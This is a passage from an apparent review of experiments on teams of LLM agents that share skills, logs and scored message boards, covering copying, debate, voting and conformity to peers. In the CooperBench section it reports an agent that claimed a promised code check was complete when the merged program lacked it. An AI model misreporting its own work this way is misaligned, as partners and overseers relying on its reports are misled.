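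If the copiers then stop searching, they stay at 91. The solo agents catch up after ten searches each and reach 95 after twenty. If the copiers instead keep searching and sharing for those twenty rounds, they make 200 searches between them and reach 99.5.

Each copier has a reason to stop searching, though. With an option worth 91, another search has only about a 9% chance of finding something better. The agent that searches does all the work, but all ten would benefit from a discovery, so each does best if another agent searches. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this problem in 1988 and showed that copying can spread through a population without raising its average success.

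Agents that explore less don't always earn less within a limited time. In a version of the experiment with unlimited options, all three models made fewer new discoveries when they watched peers, but GPT-OSS's social groups still seemed to earn more than its solo groups. That advantage nearly disappeared when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds, because a group that has stopped exploring is slow to find the new best option.

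### Agents that copy and revise skill files

Jha and colleagues next tested copying with written skills. In a preliminary experiment, agents scheduled jobs using eight ready-made procedures. Social groups outperformed solo agents that could use only their starting procedure, but most of this advantage disappeared once solo agents could also use all eight. Peers helped mainly by providing procedures that solo agents couldn't get.

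In the main experiment, groups of five agents wrote skills for following complicated instructions, and a program checked whether each answer met every requirement. Over 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill and score it on 100 training examples, test an existing skill again, or change nothing. Agents in social groups could also copy the skill a peer had just used, along with its training score. The researchers ran six groups of each kind for each of two models and tested the skills on 200 new examples.

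GLM-5.3-Flash learned sooner in social groups than in solo ones. Its accuracy averaged 1.31 points higher over the whole run, but the solo groups had nearly caught up by the end. Even the early advantage is uncertain, because the social groups happened to start slightly ahead, and subtracting the starting scores leaves 1.03 points with a standard error of 0.75. GPT-OSS-120B was no more accurate in social groups, but each group used 17.3 million fewer learning tokens, a reduction of about a third. Part of this saving comes from the rules, since a copied skill already has a score, while a new revision must be tested on all 100 examples.

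At equal token use, the social groups were 0.98 points ahead for GLM and 0.14 for GPT-OSS, and both differences could easily be due to chance. However, agents on a forum can also share facts that their peers could not reach, such as Doug's tip to Mira about the archive's export address. The experiment did not test this, because all five agents in a group used the same model and the same training examples.

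Agents built on each other's work. By the end, 83% of the skills in GPT-OSS's social groups and 57% of those in GLM's had passed from one agent to another and been revised further. But nearly all of this work started from the same few ideas. A GPT-OSS social group's five skills in use typically descended from a single first revision of the starting file, while solo groups ended with skills from 4.8 separate first revisions on average. For GLM, the figures were 2.3 for social groups and 5 for solo groups.

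Copying throughout the run worked better than copying only early. When the researchers gave each agent exactly four chances to copy, GLM groups that spread them over the run finished 2.4 points above groups that used them all in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points above solo groups. About a fifth of the skills that the early groups copied were still the unrevised starting file, compared with 4% in the other groups. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, but it wasn't statistically significant.

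Results were also promising when a simple program, instead of the language model, decided in each round whether an agent would revise its own skill or copy a peer's. These groups used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than solo groups in which a program also made the decisions, and their final accuracy was within about a point of the solo groups'. At equal token use, GLM groups in which the program chose at random between revising and copying scored 1.56 points higher than the solo groups (standard error 0.36). This was the only significant result among four such comparisons, without correction for multiple comparisons. Using UCB to pick which peer to copy was not clearly better than picking at random, perhaps because copying had left the peers with nearly identical scores.

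## Message boards where agents can score each claim

In Jha and colleagues' experiments, agents that copied each other's skill files learned sooner or spent less, but did not clearly do better for the same number of tokens. Communication has helped much more when several agents work on one hard problem at the same time, post findings on a shared board, and can run a scorer at any time to check whether a teammate's idea works. Experiments with this setup give the strongest evidence so far that agents gain from reading each other's messages.

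### Five agents with a shared log

In September 2026, Park and colleagues published tests of agent teams with no manager and no assigned roles. The agents on a team run the same model and share a folder. Each agent starts by claiming a numbered slot and writing down an approach that no teammate has taken. As it works, it adds findings to a shared log, failures to a second file and scores to a third. Under the prompt, agents must keep their own approach unless another "clearly beats it on a measured, reproduced result", and even if they switch, they must keep one difference from the approach they adopt.

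Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules, goal and controls by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails at most of the games, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily. They ran 64 solo trials on each of the 25 public games and 20 trials with each team size. A team solves a game if at least one member clears every level.

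| Game | Best of five solo agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 25 | 2.2% | 8.0% |

Teams of three solved 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three solo agents. On FT09, the teams succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 25.9% for solo agents.

Two games, LP85 and FT09, account for nearly nine tenths of the gain for teams of five, so the average poorly represents a typical game. Most games were too hard for this model with or without teammates. Teams got further than the best of five solo agents in 18 games and less far in 7. No loss was larger than 0.85 levels, while the gain on LP85 was 4.3 levels.

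Park and colleagues calculate that it takes 33 solo agents to match a team of five, but that figure depends heavily on two solo trials. On AR25 and SB26, a best-of-five rate of 7.8% means that one solo trial in 64 succeeded on each game, and those two successes account for about half of the score of 33 solo agents. If two trials had succeeded on each game, about 21 solo agents would have been enough. If none had, solo agents could never have averaged more than 4%, and no number of them would have matched the team. The team's advantage on LP85 and FT09 doesn't depend on such rare successes.

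A team of five also produced more text, about 24 million output tokens, which is nearly twice as many as five solo agents. Ten solo agents would have produced about as many tokens as the team and, by the best@k formula, solved about 3.9% of the games. The team solved about twice as many.

A single agent with a longer run did not do as well as a team. On SB26 and LP85, the researchers gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had. It never finished SB26, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%. But when five agents had to share one agent's usual number of moves, they did worse than a single agent with the same total. No team got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26. Each agent apparently needs enough moves of its own to discover something worth posting.

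The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the log, because the teams had two other possible advantages. Solo agents never had to wait, but the harness made fast team members wait for slower teammates, which may have led them to read and think more before their next move. The teams' prompt also included general advice that could help even an agent working alone, such as to switch to a different kind of approach after three attempts without progress. Testing solo agents with the same pauses and advice but no log would show how much these two differences contributed.

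### One idea passes through three agents

A packing problem shows in more detail how a message can help. Agents write a program that fits polyominoes, flat pieces made of joined squares, into as small a rectangle as possible. They can submit the program as often as they like to a scorer, which runs it on 70 hidden cases and reports the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill.

In the best three-hour run, the first two of three agents tried various ways of keeping each new piece as low as possible. Their scores stalled near 0.80 because this left enclosed gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. The first agent worked out the cause and posted a different rule, to put each piece where it touches the most occupied squares. Its own program for this was slow, and the score barely moved for about half an hour.

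The second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the first agent's code. Its faster version brought the score to nearly 0.87. It then compared every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. The third agent changed the rule to count the rectangle's walls as occupied squares too, and after further refinements the team reached 0.945.

Park and colleagues compared 20 teams of three with 60 solo agents, so both sides had 60 agents. The best team reached 0.945, the best solo agent reached 0.883, and the best published score was 0.894. Luck probably played a part in the team score, since it is the best of 20 runs. When they gave teams of four up to 72 hours, the better of two Sonnet teams reached only 0.910, compared with 0.891 for the best of 12 solo agents.

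The strongest solo agent also tried the contact rule, so this model could come up with everything in the message on its own. The team did better because a second agent turned the idea into a program that ran fast enough to use. The second agent had no good score to guide it when it took up the idea, but it could use a scorer to quickly confirm whether its own version worked.

In another test, agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four solo agents reached 3,160 and the best known human solution takes 2,461. After one agent posted a working 5,329-byte program, the other three adopted its design within ten minutes and improved different parts of it. Much later, the first agent had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970. It combined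 its version with a teammate's smaller scoring layer and reached 1,959 bytes, so a version that had fallen behind still contributed to the result. There was only one team run, so we can't tell how typical it is.

### Why teams need a score along the way

Park and colleagues call the mechanism verified progress sharing. Suppose a task has two steps. Working alone, agent A would need one hour for the first step and five for the second, while B would need four and two. Both would finish in six hours. If A can pass on its finished first step, B can complete the second in two more hours, and the team finishes in three. In general:

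best solo time = the smallest of the agents' total times

team time = the sum of the smallest times at each step

The advantage of sharing grows with the number of steps. For example, suppose that in the model a task has eight steps, each step takes one agent an hour on average, and an agent is equally likely to find the solution to its current step at any moment. If five agents work separately for four hours, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them finishes, compared with 99.9% for a team that shares every step.

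The model assumes that agents share their work instantly and that teammates can use it immediately. Real teams fall far short of that, and the researchers offer the model as an explanation rather than a forecast. It also shows that a team does worse when its agents duplicate each other's work. If the five agents search as only two independent groups, the team's chance of finishing falls to 55%. If all five do exactly the same thing, it falls to 5%, much worse than if they worked separately. This may partly explain why copying helped so little in Jha and colleagues' experiments, where the skills in a social group often came from a single first revision.

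If a task has only one step that anyone can check, the two times are equal and communication brings no advantage. Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes close to this. Its command-line tasks involve long sequences of actions, but the official verifier runs only after the agents have finished. A single Sonnet agent solved 52.5% of the tasks on average. Two solo agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either succeeded, and a team of two solved 60.7%.

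The difference between the pairs is only about one and a half tasks, too small to show that communication did harm. The solo pair also had an advantage, because it submitted two separate results while the team submitted only one. Still, there is no sign of the gains seen in the games.

Some Terminal-Bench tasks let agents run tests as they work, but the tests can miss part of the job. In a task to set up a mailing list, the available test checks that people can subscribe. The official verifier also checks that announcements arrive and that people can unsubscribe. An agent could truthfully post that its solution passes the available test, and a teammate could then build on a solution that will fail the official verifier.

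### A forum that shows each author's best score

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a forum closer to an ordinary message board. Agents could post, scan a list of titles and open individual posts, but none of this was required. The forum automatically attached the posting agent's best score so far to each post. In the prompt, the researchers asked agents to report clear successes and clear failures, with the exact change and the measured score.

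The main experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 long tasks. In almost all of them, agents worked for 12 hours. Each task had about 100 solo runs and about ten runs by teams of ten. These are five of the tasks, with higher scores always better:

| Task | Average solo agent | Best of ten solo agents | Average team of ten | Best of 100 solo agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the nodes of a graph | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
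| Complete formal proofs | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 |
| Speed up an attention layer on a GPU (KDA) | 7.27 | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 |
| Find a source of groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 |
| Speed up text generation on a GPU (Kimi-Linear) | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 |

The average team of ten beat the best of ten solo agents on eight of the 12 tasks. On the proofs and the attention layer, it also beat the best of 100 solo agents, which is hard to explain by extra attempts alone. More time didn't help solo agents much. On the graph task, their average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12.

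Wang and colleagues attribute the four losses to different causes. Team results varied a lot on the groundwater task and on a task about balancing load between GPUs. On a task about placing advertisements, ten solo agents already came close to the best score any method reached. On the text generation task, almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so the agents had little to share.

On two tasks, agents received no official score until the end and had to rely on their own checks. A team of ten did worse than ten solo agents on one of them (0.643 against 0.720) and only slightly better on the other (0.530 against 0.520). Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, especially since results vary on one of them, the load-balancing task, but these results agree with those from Terminal-Bench.

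Very small teams gained less. On the graph task, the average team of two scored 57.4 after six hours, and the better of two solo agents scored 57.6. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also benefited less on tasks it could already do well alone. The comparisons matched the number of agents, but team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as solo agents.

Wang and colleagues replaced the forum in some teams with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, so agents couldn't read each other's posts. On all three tasks they compared, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and the solo agents. The best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 on the groundwater task, below the average forum team's 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

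### How a score changes what readers adopt

Suppose an agent is stuck at 60 points on the graph task, and a teammate posts "Normalize the features first, 60 → 71" with the exact code change. The reported gain affects the stuck agent's decision in several steps.

The author has apparently run the change, so the reader can try it before untested advice. The reader can also compare the reported 71 with its own 60, which it couldn't do if the post only said "great tip". It then makes the change in its own copy and submits the result. If the score doesn't rise, it goes back to its old version, having lost a few minutes and one submission. If the score rises to 74 because the change works well with something the reader had already done, it can post the combination, and the next reader then starts from 74.

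The first reader to test a bad tip therefore tends to stop it from spreading, whereas praise can spread it through a whole thread. Suppose half of the posted changes help, and a trial raises the score for 95% of the helpful ones and 5% of the useless ones. A change that passes the trial then has a 95% chance of being helpful, compared with 60% for a change praised by one agent in the earlier invented forum. Ten copies of a model may share a mistaken opinion of a tip without affecting its score, but if the scorer is wrong, it can still mislead them all.

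The number on a post in Wang and colleagues' forum is a cruder signal than the one in this example because it is the author's best score, not a measurement of the tip. An agent in the lead can therefore post a useless tip under a high score. Readers don't seem to have relied heavily on the number. Posts by the best-scoring agent got 1.26 times an equal share of reads, and posts by the worst-scoring agents got 0.85 times. The agent in the lead received 17.5% of the team's agreement and 17.5% of its disagreement. The chance to test a change probably mattered more than the author's score. Neither this study nor Park and colleagues' compared the same board with and without scores, so the effect of the score alone is unknown.

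*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, with separate places for tested and untested claims. Every four hours, teams of agents discuss conjectures on a shared forum, where claims "carry no weight until independently verified". A shared wiki holds the best solution to each problem, and a solution gets in only if a program can check its proof. The wiki also has notes on ideas, labeled verified, promising or dead end, so agents can share a hunch without others mistaking it for a result.

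### Building on another agent's work

In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded how often agents start from each other's work. Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents shared every scored attempt, along with notes and skill files. The main test was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous best known result was 1,363 cycles. A single agent reached 1,350, and the four agents reached 1,103.

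Of the team's 596 attempts, 36% started from another agent's version of the program. These attempts set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and they produced 66% of the records. The remaining attempts therefore set a record about 5% of the time. This gap may overstate how much copying helps, because agents choose what to copy. An attempt that starts from the current best program needs only a small improvement to set a record, whereas one that starts from an agent's own weaker program first has to catch up.

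A better test is whether four agents that share do better than the best of four that don't. The sharing agents did better on all three tasks that Qu and colleagues tried, including the one measured in processor cycles. In a separate test with one agent, turning off notes and skill files worsened its result from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. This shows that an agent's own notes help it, but not that another agent's notes would help as much.

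*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system of nine agents that run machine learning experiments. The agents share a log of all results and the best program so far, called the champion, and they criticize each other's proposals on a forum before running them. In one test, the researchers turned off the comment threads but kept the scores. In another, the agents shared nothing.

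| Task | Full system | No comments | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Predict a heart risk from drugs | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predict communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Train a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on every task, and removing comments hurt most on the blood protein task. On the first two tasks, though, agents that shared results without comments did worse than agents that shared nothing. Perhaps a shared champion draws everyone toward one approach when nobody can object to it. But each condition had only one run, so the difference could also be due to chance. The language model result is more reliable, because repeated runs on that task typically differed by only about 0.0007.

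Random variation also makes the shared scores less trustworthy. The same program can score higher or lower depending on its random starting values, and a lucky program that becomes champion misleads every agent that builds on it. The system therefore accepts an improvement at once only if it is more than twice the typical variation. If the improvement is smaller, the system runs the program again and accepts it only if the second run also beats the champion. If the champion's recorded score is its true average and the variation follows a bell curve, a change that does nothing will still pass about 26% of the time, compared with 50% without the rule.

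Boards with automatic scoring also exist outside controlled experiments. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, an open platform with a public leaderboard and discussion threads, where agents have set new records on 11 open mathematical problems. The records don't measure how much the discussion contributed, since a strong agent might have set some of them alone.

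### When a team gets too large

Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of 16 to 100 agents on four of their tasks. Scores rose with team size at first, but teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64 on all four tasks. They did only one or two runs per task at the largest sizes. If size made no difference, all four scores would still fall by chance about one time in 16.

Agents in a large team may all settle on the same solution. In one team of nine on the groundwater task, six of the eight other agents resubmitted a teammate's new best answer within ten minutes of its post, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Agents in large teams may also be overloaded by the number of posts. The forum showed small teams every title, but in teams of 64 and 100, which produced thousands of posts, it listed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts.

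Dividing 100 agents into ten separate teams worked better. The best of the ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Separate teams can't copy each other, and the experimenter gets ten results to choose from. If results follow a bell curve, the expected best of N is

expected best = average + (standard deviation × a)

where a depends only on N and is 1.54 for ten results and 2.51 for 100. On the graph task, solo agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 92.1 for the best of ten. The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. Ten teams provide fewer results than 100 solo agents, but their higher average more than makes up for it. A single team of 100 provides one result, so it has to rely entirely on its average.

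Gao and colleagues tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the largest team was never the best. On a task about a virus protein, scores fell steadily from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with 14. These too were mostly single runs, but they give no reason to expect that adding agents to one board will keep improving scores.

### Lasting ability or better joint search

Nearly all the results from these studies measure how well a group solves one problem while its members can read each other's posts. None of the studies took an agent away from the board and gave it a new task, as the retention test for Mira would require.

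Individual team members improved during the games. Park and colleagues scored each agent on how many levels it cleared and how few moves it needed compared with people. The average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, against 3.8% for the average solo agent and 8.8% for the best of five solo agents. Each member played its own copy of the game and couldn't advance through a teammate's success, so the agents that read the posts must have played better themselves.

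They could have done so by learning how the game works or by copying moves. Everyone on a team plays the same game, so an agent may be able to clear a level by repeating the moves a teammate posted, without knowing why they work. Learning a rule, such as what one of the controls does, could also help on later levels. In the terms used at the start, the moves are an answer and the rule is an observation, and a log can contain both. The agents that resubmitted a teammate's groundwater solution also raised their scores, but only by copying an answer.

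An experimenter could tell these apart by stopping a team after the fourth level of LP85 and starting two new agents at the fifth, only one of them with the team's log. The log would contain no moves for that level, so the agent that had it could benefit only from what the team had learned about the game.

The most general result so far concerns a program that the agents made. Gao and colleagues had a team of agents improve an existing method for predicting how mutations affect proteins, using one dataset. They then applied the finished method, unchanged, to all 217 datasets in a benchmark. The average correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.657 to 0.700. The program clearly works on datasets other than the one used to develop it, and anyone can now use it. The test didn't measure whether the agents became better at designing such programs.

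Another of their experiments suggests that a team's written record isn't always enough to pass on its advantage. A solo agent and a team started with the same champion program for training a small language model and the same list of failed approaches. The team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting program. The solo agent found none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and it never tried the change that gave the team its first improvement.

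## Why some exchanges help and others do not

The teams on scored boards had two advantages that agents on an ordinary forum often lack. Their prompts asked them to report what they found, and they could usually run a scorer to check whether a borrowed idea worked. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of November, describes an experiment in which the agents were not asked to share. Agents can gain a lot from a board that nobody asks them to use, but most models don't.

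### Five copies and eight hidden functions

In each run, five copies of one model worked in separate folders to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions, but nobody told them the functions were the same. Each function turns six numbers into one, but only three of the six affect the result, and the copies had to find out which. Each copy could choose a few inputs per function (eight in the main comparison), see the exact outputs, and then write a program to predict the output for any other input.

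The prompt asked each agent to predict its own functions as accurately as possible. For half of the runs, the researchers added one sentence announcing a shared message board, and gave the agents tools to read it and post on it. They said nothing about other agents or about cooperating. They then tested each program on 4,096 new inputs per function:

score = 1 / (1 + mean squared error)

The researchers scaled the functions so that a program that always answers zero scores about 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The table shows averages over ten sets of functions.

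| Model | Score without a board | Posts per run with a board | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
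| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.01 |

Three models gained substantially. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, Sol's rose by 0.113, and Astra's by 0.104. Argon was the weakest of these three without a board and easily the best with one. If every function had the average score, Argon's mean squared error would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.06.

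The number of posts doesn't explain the gains. Argon and Sol posted about equally often, yet Argon gained nearly three times as much. Astra posted more than either and gained the least of the three. DeepSeek V4 Pro posted eight times per run and gained nothing.

Fable's gain of 0.012 is tiny, but its 95% confidence interval (0.005 to 0.020) excludes zero. The gain is very unlikely to have come from other agents' advice, because only 4% of Fable agents read a peer's message in these runs. With 13 models, there is about an even chance that at least one interval would exclude zero by luck.

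Argon's gain probably comes from more than elicitation. An agent that has used its eight observations of a function can get more only from its peers, and five agents together can collect 40. Testing solo agents with 40 observations would show how much of the gain came from the extra data and how much from good planning, but Eichhorn and colleagues tested solo Argon agents with only eight.

### Unread posts and late reports

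In most of the Fable runs, agents looked at the empty board, solved the functions alone, and posted a summary when they had finished. When the researchers allowed 16 or 32 observations per function, no Fable agent read its peers' posts on the shared functions, so those posts could not help other agents, however accurate or well written they were. The board sent no notifications, so an agent that had found it empty would see later posts only if it chose to check again.

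A post can also arrive too late to be of much use. In one Astra run, the four agents that could communicate did not share results until each had made seven of its eight observations per function. In an Argon run with the same functions, one agent asked the others early on to "please HOLD your queries". The others waited for its first results and then tested inputs that complemented them. One agent worked out which inputs affect each other, two others built models of those interactions, and another combined their work with everyone's observations.

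The timing matters because agents can use up most of their observations repeating the same tests. To find out which of the six inputs affect a function, an agent might make one baseline observation and then change each input in turn, for a total of seven observations. If all five agents do this separately, they use 35 of their 40 observations and may learn little more than one agent would. If one agent does it for everyone, 33 observations remain for studying the three inputs that matter.

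The kinds of message also differed. Instructions to peers made up 18% of Argon's statements, compared with 9% for Astra and 8% for Sol. Of Fable's statements, 92% were assertions, and none asked a peer for information or answered a peer's request for it. GPT-6 Astra sorted the statements into these categories and no person checked its work, so small differences mean little. Eichhorn and colleagues consider Argon's early planning a plausible explanation for its larger gain, but they base this on reading a few runs. An experiment could test this explanation by telling Astra's agents to make no observations until they had agreed on a plan.

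### When peers have little to offer

The researchers also varied how many functions the agents shared (none, four or all eight) and how many observations each agent could make per function (4, 8, 16 or 32). They did this with Luna, Terra, Sol, Astra and Fable.

Luna never posted. The other four posted more on average when they shared functions, though the overall effect was statistically significant only for Astra. For Sol, sharing mattered mainly with 8 and 16 observations. With 16, Sol's agents made about 3.5 posts per run before they first read a peer's message, whether or not they shared any functions. After that they made 7.7 posts if they shared none and 31.8 if they shared all eight. Apparently they tried to make contact in either case and continued only if it was worthwhile. In one run without shared functions, a peer proposed pooling data, and a Sol agent replied that their values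 didn't match and never posted again.

That agent did the right thing, since a peer's data about a different function can't improve its predictions. It could also easily find out that the functions differed by comparing their outputs for the same input. An agent on a forum usually can't tell so easily whether a stranger's newsletter, browser or file system resembles its own.

The number of observations has a less consistent effect. Research on social learning in people and other animals predicts that individuals will turn to others when learning alone is hard, so agents should communicate most when they have the fewest observations. Terra and Fable did post more when they had fewer observations, but Sol and Astra posted most, and gained most, with 8 and 16. With 4, Sol and Astra often asked for general advice and didn't notice that they had the same functions, although pooling their observations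 would have given them 20 instead of 4. With 32, the gains largely disappeared. One Sol agent noted, "Having 32 for each is probably enough".

A small allowance also leaves peers with less to share, so this part of the experiment changes both how much help an agent needs and how much is available. To measure the score gains for different amounts of sharing, the researchers compared every group with solo agents that all had the same eight functions, even when the group's members had different ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from the functions themselves.

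These results all come from one type of task and from groups of identical models. The observations were exact, posting carried no penalty, and no agent had a reason to mislead another. The researchers set every model to low reasoning effort, so models that stayed silent might behave differently at a higher setting. They recorded which messages agents read, but generally not whether the agents used them.

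### Two programmers with separate copies of the code

An observation in the function experiment is either right or wrong, and an agent that doubts it can use one of its own observations to check. Messages about work in progress are harder to check. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and saw only the description of its own feature, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The benchmark has 652 such tasks, from 12 open-source projects.

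Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. MiniMax-M2 had a similar gap. Two smaller Qwen3 models had smaller gaps, but they also did worse alone.

The solo agent reads both descriptions and has nothing to merge, so this gap doesn't measure the value of messages. The researchers tested that by comparing pairs that could communicate with pairs that couldn't, and found no significant difference in success for any of the five models. Unread messages can't explain this result, because the software put every message into the recipient's next prompt.

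The messages reduced the number of conflicts when the researchers merged the code, which means that agents could agree on who would edit which lines. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. But code that merges without conflicts can still fail. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their functions should use.

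Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. In the other 26%, agents failed to communicate at all, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Some messages also arrived too late to affect a decision, as in the Astra run.

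In one of the broken promises, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the work as complete. Its partner couldn't see that agent's copy of the code and relied on the report, but the merged program didn't contain the check. If agents had to paste their changes into the message, the partner could have seen that the check was missing. Khatua and colleagues recommend something similar, and found that successful pairs mentioned specific files and line numbers more often.

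They also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if every extra agent brings another feature that has to work. If features succeed or fail independently, 68.6% for two implies about 83% for each feature, which gives 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured decline is steeper, so larger groups seem to have more trouble coordinating.

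### Debate compared with a simple vote

Agents discussing a factual question often have no code to run and no observation to repeat. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether discussion helps in such cases. Five copies of a small model answered each question, read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. The group's final answer was the one most agents gave. The researchers compared this with a vote on the agents' original answers.

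Across seven sets of questions, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72%, the best form of debate 74%, and a vote without debate 77%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. On simple arithmetic, the vote among Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, but the group's accuracy fell to 67% after three rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls. Suppose an agent has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from agents like itself and adds a ball for each. On average three of the five are right, which leaves it with 9 balls out of 15, or 60% again. In general:

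expected belief after a round = belief before the round

A process with this property is called a martingale. A single debate can make the agents more or less accurate, but on average it does not improve their accuracy. Voting does help. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority answer is right 68% of the time. After a debate, the agents' answers are no longer independent, so voting improves accuracy less.

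The model leaves out agents' reasons. If a message contains an argument or calculation the reader can check, a right answer should attract more agents than a wrong one, and belief in it should rise. The researchers imitated an ideal check by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 83% with this check, compared with 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for the vote. Scored boards provide an imperfect version of this check, since an agent can keep a working program when a teammate's idea makes it worse.

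### Deference to a majority

The urn model treats all answers alike, but real language models may give too much weight to agreement. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five families abandoned, on average, 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. GPT-4o abandoned 24.4%, and the much smaller Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3%.

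The peers' record also mattered. If they had been right in earlier rounds, the average rose to 31.3%. When they had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer, the models abandoned 47.2% of their own right answers. The earlier errors had apparently made the models distrust anything the group said, so a series of bad posts can lead agents to reject a good one.

Those models are old, but Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found similar behavior in 23 open models released between 2023 and 2026. Four peers who agreed on a wrong answer reversed 22.8% of the models' right answers on a broad test of knowledge, 54.8% on hard science questions, and 71.0% on short questions about facts such as dates. Lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn, inflate the figures for the multiple-choice tests. But among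 answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, four peers still reversed 14.7% on the general test and 34.4% on the science questions.

Models yielded to their peers most often when they could not work out the answer themselves. An agent that reads a new observation on a forum is in the same position. Peers were less persuasive when they stressed their certainty than when they simply stated the answer. Giving a brief reason made them slightly more persuasive on the general test.

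Making agents more stubborn is a poor remedy, because they also need to accept correction when their peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept right answers against wrong peers and how often they accepted correction from right ones. On the general test, a prompt to double-check the answer improved the first measure by 7.9 points but worsened the second by 15.3. Five such prompts all had this kind of trade-off. Step-by-step reasoning improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, but it had the same trade-off as the other methods on the science and factual questions.

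Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, also found that reasoning helps. In 12 open models, it cut the rate at which agents adopted a wrong majority's answer from 13.3% to 6.7%. Without reasoning, meaningless labels swayed the models. An agent assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if its peers were also blue, and 4.2% of the time if they were green.

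### Compromise below the best member

A group can also waste good information by compromising between it and less informed opinions. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a classic exercise in which people rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about every item. The teams discussed the ranking for four rounds, and the researchers added up how many places each item was from its correct position.

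The teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's. When the researchers told the teams who the expert was, their error was still 82% higher, so failing to recognize the expert wasn't the main problem. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another agent replied by suggesting a compromise position.
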